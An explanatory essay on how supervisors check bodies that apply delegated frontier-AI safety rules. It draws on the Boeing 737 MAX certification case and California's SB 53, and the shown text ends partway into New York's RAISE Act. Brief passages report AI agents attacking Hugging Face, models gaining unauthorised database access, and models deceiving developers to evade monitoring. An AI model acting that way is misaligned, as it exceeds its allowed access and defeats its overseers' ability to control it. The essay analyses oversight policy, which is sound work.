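# Checking that delegated AI safety rules are applied faithfully to frontier systems

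## What is delegated, and what it means to check it

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models and agents that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislatures and governments rarely test the safety of these systems directly. More often, they set a goal, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and delegate two tasks to another body: working out what the goal requires of a particular model, and making sure the developer does it. That body may be a national regulator, a licensed private auditor or the developer's own safety staff. Whoever set the goal then needs a way to know whether that body is applying it as intended, which is a separate problem from making the models safe.

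The parties form a chain. The supervisor is at the top, delegating the task and remaining answerable for the result. Next come the subordinate body, which applies the rules, then the developer, and finally the AI system. An auditor is checking the system when it tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and checking the developer when it reads the developer's files to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised. The supervisor learns little about the auditor from either exercise. It needs a second-order check, meaning a check on the body that does the checking.

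Other fields routinely check their auditors. In Japan, as *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes, certification bodies audit firms against international standards, and an accreditation body examines the certification bodies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain, which oversee auditors. A company can do something similar internally. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes internal auditors who report to the board's audit committee, so that the managers they audit do not control what the board hears. For frontier AI, oversight of auditors is still mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved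 standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The chain can also run through a single document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the board or a regulator decides. Sometimes one actor both reviews and decides, which shortens the process but removes a check.

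### Why rule-makers delegate

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for leaving the details to others. It distinguishes rules, which prescribe or prohibit a specific behaviour, from principles, which state an objective and leave the regulated firm to decide how to meet it. For example, a rule might set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, where a principle would tell drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. In frontier AI, a rule might require a fixed protocol for testing models, and a principle might require that systems be safe and secure. Most real requirements fall between the two.

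They argue that a specific rule only helps if its drafter knows which behaviour reduces the risk, and that for many frontier safety practices nobody knows this with much confidence. The risks change quickly, the science of testing for them is young, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. For example, testers need the right prompts, tools and extra training to find out what a model can do. The best methods can differ a good deal between models, and the developer's own staff know them best. A detailed protocol written by a regulator would therefore probably miss things at the start, become outdated, and encourage developers to tick boxes.

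Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin by mandating high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' own capacity. As best practices emerge, they want the regime to move towards specific rules. They reviewed nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023 and concluded that duties to report information about models can already be quite specific, because the relevant categories are fairly clear and developers have commercial reasons to withhold information. They think duties to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now.

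Schuett and colleagues also list seven assumptions behind this advice, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if one or more of them fails. Two matter most here. One is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether this favours principles or rules, since a company that would read a principle in its own favour might also game a rule. The other is that regulators are better placed to judge a developer's practices than to write detailed rules. The advice depends heavily on this second assumption, but they do little to demonstrate it. It is plausible that judging practices is easier than writing rules. But Buhl and colleagues name limited capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles to using them, and they report criticism from other industries that such cases give a false sense of assurance,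 because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. If judging practices turns out to be nearly as hard as writing rules, regulators who delegate the rules give up control for less benefit than Schuett and colleagues suggest.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a higher-level body may want to delegate the task of specifying a requirement only if it can oversee the lower-level body or reverse the delegation. Their example of a bad candidate is an industry-dominated standards organisation with an opaque process, from which the regulator cannot take the task back. A regulator can keep some control over such a body by reserving the power to decide whether complying with the body's standard counts as complying with the law.

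Another reason to delegate is that courts, investigative powers and legal traditions differ between jurisdictions, and a local authority knows its own. The European Union can delegate through a Directive, which member states must write into their national law, or set the rules itself through a Regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

### What central control offers in return

A single body can apply the rules equally strictly to every developer, while ten bodies will probably differ in strictness even if they all act in good faith. This matters more for AI models than for restaurants, because a model approved in one place can be in use everywhere within hours. If approval from any one authority opens the whole market, developers can go to the most lenient authority, and its standard becomes the effective standard for everyone. Central control also keeps scarce specialists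 together. Thirty specialists in one office can cover biology, cyber security and model behaviour in some depth. Split among ten authorities, there would be three in each office, and some offices would have nobody for one of these fields.

Whether to apply a requirement centrally or delegate it is a separate question from whether to write it as a rule or a principle. A supervisor can hand a precise rule to ten authorities, or apply a vague principle itself. But the two choices interact, because the vaguer the requirement, the more the outcome depends on who interprets it, and the more a second-order check has to cover. Schuett and colleagues note that principles are harder to verify and often costlier to enforce, that they can leave gaps in accountability, and that they allow regulators to treat firms differently.

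Regulators often delegate because they have too much to inspect. Aviation authorities, for example, have far more aircraft and parts to inspect than inspectors. This reason is weak for frontier AI because there are few developers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, meaning a developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. A well-staffed supervisor could look at each of them directly. Supervisors in this field delegate mainly because they lack expertise and access, and they can acquire both over time if a legislature pays for it. Delegation in frontier AI therefore seems more like a temporary stage than a permanent necessity, which fits the advice to build capacity urgently.

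### Four questions about faithful application

A subordinate body applies the rules faithfully when it applies them in practice, to the systems they were meant for, and as strictly as intended. Dividing this into four questions is useful because a body can pass on any one of them and fail on the next.

*Has the body adopted the rules?* This is the easiest question to answer, because the supervisor can read the statute, the audit manual or the company policy. Homewood and colleagues call such material structural information. It shows how an organisation intends to govern itself, and the most minimal review they describe uses nothing else.

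To apply the rules, an authority needs enough technical staff and enough access to developers' systems. Access is the harder of the two to get. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, and developers who grant more access do so under private contracts that let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The same group propose four levels of assurance for audits. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and as of January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, then, a supervisor who relies on auditors cannot be sure that the developer has not misled them.

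To check whether the body applies the rules in real cases, the supervisor needs what Homewood and colleagues call procedural and operational information, such as internal reports and staff interviews. It also needs to see decisions that went against a developer. If the body has never refused or delayed anything, that could mean the companies it oversees are very careful, or that it isn't checking them.

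*Do those cases include the newest models and those used only internally?* This question is especially important for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it, and that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. An auditor may have accurate records on an earlier model while the developer's engineers already use its successor every day. The agent incidents of 2026, several of which began in developers' own tests, are examples of what such an audit can miss. To answer the question, a supervisor needs technical information, starting with a complete list of the developer's models.

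Homewood and colleagues also separate compliance, whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, whether the framework and how the company implements it are good enough for the risk. The distinction is easier to draw for rules than for principles. If the law requires only that risk be acceptable, an auditor who confirms that a company followed its own lax policy has checked compliance but not whether the risk is acceptable.

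### The tools

The supervisor has a fairly short list of instruments, and most of them exist in other regulated industries.

- **Records and reporting.** The subordinate body keeps a file on each case and tells the supervisor regularly what it examined, found and did. This is cheap, but the supervisor sees only what the body wrote down.
- **Audits of the subordinate body.** The supervisor or an accreditor examines its methods, staffing and independence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports a board that would monitor AI auditors and determine the scope and standards of their work.
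- **Back-checks.** Someone independent of the first inspector repeats the inspection on a sample of cases. This is the most direct way to estimate what the first inspector missed.
- **Whistleblower channels.** Staff at the developer or the subordinate body can go past their superiors with legal protection. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, count such protection among the ways to give regulators a view of development.
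- **Publication.** Outsiders can compare published findings with what they observe. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them.
- **Sanctions on the subordinate body.** The supervisor can discipline, fine or disqualify an auditor who applies the rules loosely, whether or not the developer did anything wrong.
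- **Step-in powers.** The supervisor can take the task back or act on the developer directly. This is the legal form of the condition that delegation should be reversible.

Each added check costs money and exposes more secrets. A back-check gives a second team of outsiders access to the same material as the first. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, and a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, though some tell reviewers things they had not told management.

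### An invented example of detection

The numbers in this example are invented, and only illustrate how the probabilities at each link of the chain multiply. Suppose a developer can save 10 million by skipping a required safety test. The auditor notices the breach with probability 0.6. If it notices, it reports the breach with a probability of only 0.5, perhaps because the developer pays its fees. The supervisor acts on a report with probability 0.7.

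0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

So the supervisor punishes 21% of breaches, although no single step looks hopeless. A developer who cares only about expected profit, and keeps the 10 million saving even when caught, will skip the test unless the fine exceeds about 48 million (10 million ÷ 0.21).

A second channel, such as a protected line for employees, might lead to punishment in 20% of breaches independently of the auditor. A breach would then go unpunished only if it escaped both routes, so the total chance of punishment would rise to 1 − (0.79 × 0.80), or about 37%, and the necessary fine would fall to about 27 million. To get the same result from the auditor alone, the supervisor would have to raise the auditor's rate of reporting from 0.5 to nearly 0.9, which is probably harder than arranging a rather weak second channel. The gain depends on the two routes being independent, however. If the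 employees' line catches only breaches that the auditor's route would have caught anyway, the total stays at 21%.

The example also shows why a supervisor can learn little about a body from the reports it sends up. This auditor reports 30 out of 100 breaches. An auditor that notices the same share of breaches, but reports every one it notices, would also send up 30 reports if there were only 50 breaches. The supervisor could begin to tell the two apart by back-checking a sample of the files that each auditor passed.

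The model assumes that every breach is a calculated choice, though some will be mistakes that no fine deters, and it leaves out delay and false accusations. Its largest omission is harm that no fine can repair. Schuett and colleagues point out that the costs of frontier AI to others might exceed what developers could pay in compensation. A company cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets, and a penalty after a catastrophe does not undo the harm. For such risks the supervisor needs preventive measures, such as a licence or a safety case that the developer must submit before release, and the power to step in quickly. The relevant figure is then the share of breaches that somebody stops in time. In the invented example that share is at most 21%, or 37% with the second channel, however large the fine.

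## Boeing and the American aviation regulator: safety approval delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before it enters service. Many of the people who check a manufacturer's work for the FAA are the manufacturer's own employees, and the agency has relied on them for more than 50 years. US airlines became very safe over that period, but the arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

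Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They examined delegation only at Boeing, so their findings may not hold for other manufacturers.

### How the delegation works

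The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to have a unit of its employees make findings on the FAA's behalf. During the MAX project these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing's other engineers had to show that a design met the rules, and a representative decided whether it did. The FAA was then supposed to review the representatives' work according to risk and issue a type certificate, which approves the design.

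The representatives legally act for the FAA, but View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* points out that Boeing employs and pays them. A Boeing vice president headed the unit during the MAX project. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already warned, in a report for fiscal year 2012, that ODA significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who do this work.

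The FAA remains responsible for the result. It was meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep anything safety-critical or novel for its own engineers. But according to the House committee, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These counts give trivial and critical tasks equal weight, so which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than how many.

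### How MCAS passed through the system

One of them concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that was new to the 737. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

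Boeing had a financial reason to downplay the software. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. In a 2011 contract, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

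The House committee traced what happened next:

- **November 2012.** While Boeing was assessing the hazards of MCAS, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator to respond when the software activated uncommanded. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
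- **June 2013.** Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative concurred.
- **December 2015.** A representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- **March 2016.** Two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
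- **June 2016.** After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues dismissed both concerns, and the representative did not take his to the FAA.

Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses after the redesign. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times in the first, until the pilots could not recover.

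The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, for which the FAA brought in experts from other countries' aviation authorities. Boeing never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more FAA scrutiny. I think the central weakness was that the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own descriptions to decide what to review itself, even though Boeing's costs would rise if the FAA kept more of the review.

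### Why the warnings stayed inside Boeing

The House committee found several cases in which the representatives did not pass on what they knew and had no obligation to. Their job was to decide whether a design complied, and a worrying simulator result was not itself a finding of non-compliance. The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. A supervisor who had audited the files for procedural compliance might have found little wrong.

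The representatives also worked under pressure. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but a supervisor who depends on these people to speak up should be alarmed if more than a quarter are afraid to.

The joint review found that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had only 45 staff for about 1,500 representatives, while the inspector general counted 42 staff. By the joint review's count, 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is about one engineer for every 62 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. An earlier inspector-general audit had found that FAA oversight of ODA units often identified paperwork errors instead of problems that could affect critical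 systems.

The FAA was also under outside pressure, so more staff would not have solved everything. In a draft 2020 survey, 56% of employees in its certification service said there was too much external influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. They answered after the crashes, which may have affected their answers, but the House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests even during the MAX's recertification. Taking a task back from a company helps less if the company can still influence the officials who take it over.

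### The corrections

The FAA had tried sanctions before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve a series of enforcement cases and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit also had to stop advocating for the company. The full $36 million would have been a small fraction of what Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract alone.

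The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA itself to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit and prohibits company supervisors from interfering with their work. Both changes address the representatives' dependence on Boeing for their jobs, though Boeing still pays them. Two months later, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*).

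The FAA also used its step-in power over a different task, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs to confirm it is safe to operate. According to the FAA (2026), the agency stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. These dates rule out the link that Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) draws between the withdrawal and an accident in 2024.

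Issuing these certificates itself would not have helped the FAA catch MCAS, which was part of the approved design, but it could have helped with another defect. Boeing delivered about 200 MAX aircraft, most of them without a working warning for when the two sensors disagreed, although the approved design included one. An authorized representative learned of this in 2017 and accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020.

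In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft was almost new, and the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself for four years. Taking that power away from Boeing had not prevented the accident, probably because an inspector at the end of the production line sees little of how workers assembled the aircraft. The FAA then capped MAX production, at 38 aircraft a month according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

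The FAA had nearly let Boeing issue the certificates again before that accident. View from the Wing, an aviation blog, reports that officials tried to do this in August 2023, and that the inspector general later found they had no objective criteria for the decision. Inspectors were finding more problems with the 737 at the time, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections.

The FAA was more careful the second time it delegated certification to Boeing. It allowed Boeing to issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with its own inspectors (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA said that its findings on production quality and Boeing's had been comparable, and it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors still audit the factories and plan to spend more time on the earlier stages of production.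 Boeing's wider ODA, which the FAA never withdrew, runs for three years from May 2025.

Because Boeing and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, the FAA could compare Boeing's results with those of its own inspectors, which Boeing's reports alone did not allow. This was weaker than a true back-check because the two teams inspected different aircraft. Similar results could mean that Boeing's staff were as strict as the FAA's, or that both missed the same kinds of defects. The FAA's announcement gives neither the defect counts nor the threshold for "comparable", so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

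### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could not do the certification work itself. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, who know the aircraft far better. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

The MCAS record partly supports them. Boeing's representatives identified the single-sensor problem before the FAA certified the aircraft, so the expertise that justifies delegation existed, but their finding didn't reach the FAA. It is also unclear whether FAA engineers would have found the flaw alone. After batteries on the 787 caught fire in 2013, accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA's review had missed this.

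Defenders also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018 while flying more than 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that the whole system worked, including pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. It is weaker evidence about ODA, because the FAA fully implemented ODA only in 2009, when much of the fleet already existed. The figure also excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The House committee thought the record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

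I think the evidence supports delegating some of the safety approval work to the manufacturer, but not the way the FAA did on the 737 MAX. The FAA needed its own engineers to review MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and it needed Boeing's representatives to tell it what they already knew.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FAA failed despite having written design standards and decades of in-house expertise. AI regulators have much less of either, so they would probably be worse at detecting lenient safety decisions. Investigators could compare Boeing's ten-second result with a published assumption of four seconds. If an AI developer's safety staff found something worrying about a model, there would often be no agreed number to compare it with, and a regulator would struggle to show that the staff had been too lenient.

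But missing standards and expertise were not the main reason MCAS was approved. The FAA could have required its representatives at Boeing to report serious safety concerns even when a design complied with the rules, and required a fresh review after Boeing redesigned MCAS. An AI regulator could impose similar duties on developers without first matching their technical knowledge. Staff might still keep quiet under pressure, so they would need protection against retaliation.

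The FAA's treatment of design changes is especially relevant to AI. It approved the MAX as an amendment to a certificate first issued in 1967, and the joint review warned that focusing on the changed parts can miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft. AI developers also build on earlier models, and they can change what a system does by giving it new tools or more autonomy. If the developer decides whether an update is big enough to need new safety tests, it has the same incentive to treat the change as minor that Boeing had in 2013.

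The Boeing case also complicates the argument that regulators could supervise frontier AI developers directly, since there are only a few of them. The FAA office oversaw only Boeing, and its 45 staff still appear to have been too few.

An AI regulator could do better than the FAA in one respect. It can have its own team and the developer's team test the same version of a model separately, which would be a real check on the developer's results, provided the developer gives both teams the same access.

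Other differences make delegation riskier for AI. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to act for the FAA, whereas the staff who apply AI developers' own safety frameworks generally work only for the developer. Aviation also has international audits of national authorities. Plane crashes are also obvious, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second one, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so. Harm from an AI system may be harder to trace to its cause.

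## Developers' own safety frameworks under California, New York and Illinois law

AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and for years no law dealt specifically with a developer that ignored its own framework. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require the largest developers to have one. The state is the supervisor, and the developer's safety staff are the subordinate body that applies the rules. As at Boeing, these staff work for the company that has to follow the rules, but the AI developer also writes them, which Boeing did not.

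The three laws require much the same things of developers and differ mainly in how the state can find out whether a developer complies. California relies on what companies and their employees report. New York is adding a specialised office, and Illinois will require an annual outside audit.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

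The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

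A large developer must write a framework for managing these risks, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

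Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

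The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents of that type to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

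SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the developer has done in response. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

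These protections address the fear of reprisals that Boeing's staff reported. But SB 53 doesn't require employees to report their concerns to the state, and Boeing's representatives had no such obligation either. The special protections also exclude engineers who notice a problem but have no safety role, although California's general whistleblower law still covers them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026).

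A developer that breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the invented example in the first section, the state punished 21% of breaches. At that rate, the expected penalty for a violation would be at most $210,000, and a developer that cared only about profit would skip any required test that cost more. The real deterrent is probably larger, because a long breach might count as several violations and the publicity could cost more than the fine.

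California's Attorney General can also use laws more powerful than SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaks its framework. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If Bonta wins, these older laws will have given California something closer to a step-in power, though the state could use it only after an attack and a lawsuit.

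### What California can verify

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. It explains that the law is meant to produce evidence that eases a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

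The statute relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, may review reports from the public, and receives the summaries on internal use. But the act gives OES no power to test a model, inspect a developer or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the act has no dedicated regulator and no binding regulatory authority. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General write rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version replaced this with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature.

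Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to check. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but not a list of the models in use. OES could receive accurate summaries on time every quarter and still know nothing about a model that the developer never assessed. Failing to assess the model might violate the developer's framework, but OES couldn't detect the violation without first learning that the model existed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that such reports may be difficult to verify and suggests that outside assessors could help.

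The state-commissioned report that preceded SB 53 warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification of companies' claims (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). SB 53 left out the third-party audits that had been in SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

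There is little public evidence so far on how well the reporting works. In early 2026, OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The act does not require OES's anonymised annual report on incidents, or the Attorney General's report on whistleblowers, until 1 January 2027. Until these reports appear, outsiders will find it hard to tell how many incidents developers reported in the first year.

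Singer and colleagues report that some models that year found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and some gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. They expect more such incidents, and say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The recommendation about incident information matters particularly because "trust but verify" cannot produce good evidence if developers don't have to report the most informative incidents.

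The study's list of contributors also shows how few people have the necessary expertise. Since working on it, one writer has moved to OES, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. California can hire people who understand frontier AI, but it has to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

### The developer writes the rule

SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover and leaves the content to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. One developer could decide that a model is dangerous once it gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and another could wait until the model can guide the novice through the whole process. Both would comply if they followed their own frameworks. The Attorney General can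 punish a developer for breaking a strict framework but has no obvious way to punish one for following a lax one.

A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum gives developers a reason to be vague, and may lead them to promise less. Suppose one company promises to delay any release if a model scores above 20% on a named test, and another promises to take appropriate measures. The first company takes on more legal risk because a court can easily check its promise, even though its framework is more useful to the public.

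Singer and colleagues think early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. More detail would make compliance easier to check, but it could also commit a developer to tests that soon become outdated, a problem Schuett and colleagues raise about specific rules. California has few ways to settle how much detail is needed, since no agency can write binding rules on it. The Attorney General could argue in court that a very vague framework does not "describe" the developer's approach as the act requires, but that would be a slow way to set a standard.

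Under SB 53, developers can also rewrite their frameworks without anyone's permission. They must review them at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification. The developer also first decides whether a change is material, much as Boeing decided how to describe its changes to MCAS.

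In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an important pledge from its policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The case for the change is that a company that pauses while a close rival carries on may lose its position without making anyone safer. A regulator might have accepted that serious argument. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and it removed the pledge for the circumstances in which keeping it would hurt the company most. A developer could remove a similar pledge from the framework it publishes under SB 53, as long as it gave its reasons within 30 days.

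Publishing the changes still has some value because researchers and journalists can compare versions, and the company has to defend the new one in public. A developer that says it follows a framework it has abandoned may also break the ban on false statements. A stronger law could let developers tighten their frameworks at once but require them to notify the supervisor before loosening them. The supervisor could then object before the change took effect, and developers could still respond quickly to new risks.

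Newsom's panel recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would directly address the main weakness of SB 53, but it needs new legislation. It also requires the state to write good standards, and SB 53 is designed on the assumption that the state can't. A modest minimum still seems feasible. For example, the state could require developers to test for certain dangers before using a model extensively, and let them choose the methods.

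### New York's supervising office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the act requires as identical to California's, and the definition of catastrophic risk is the same.

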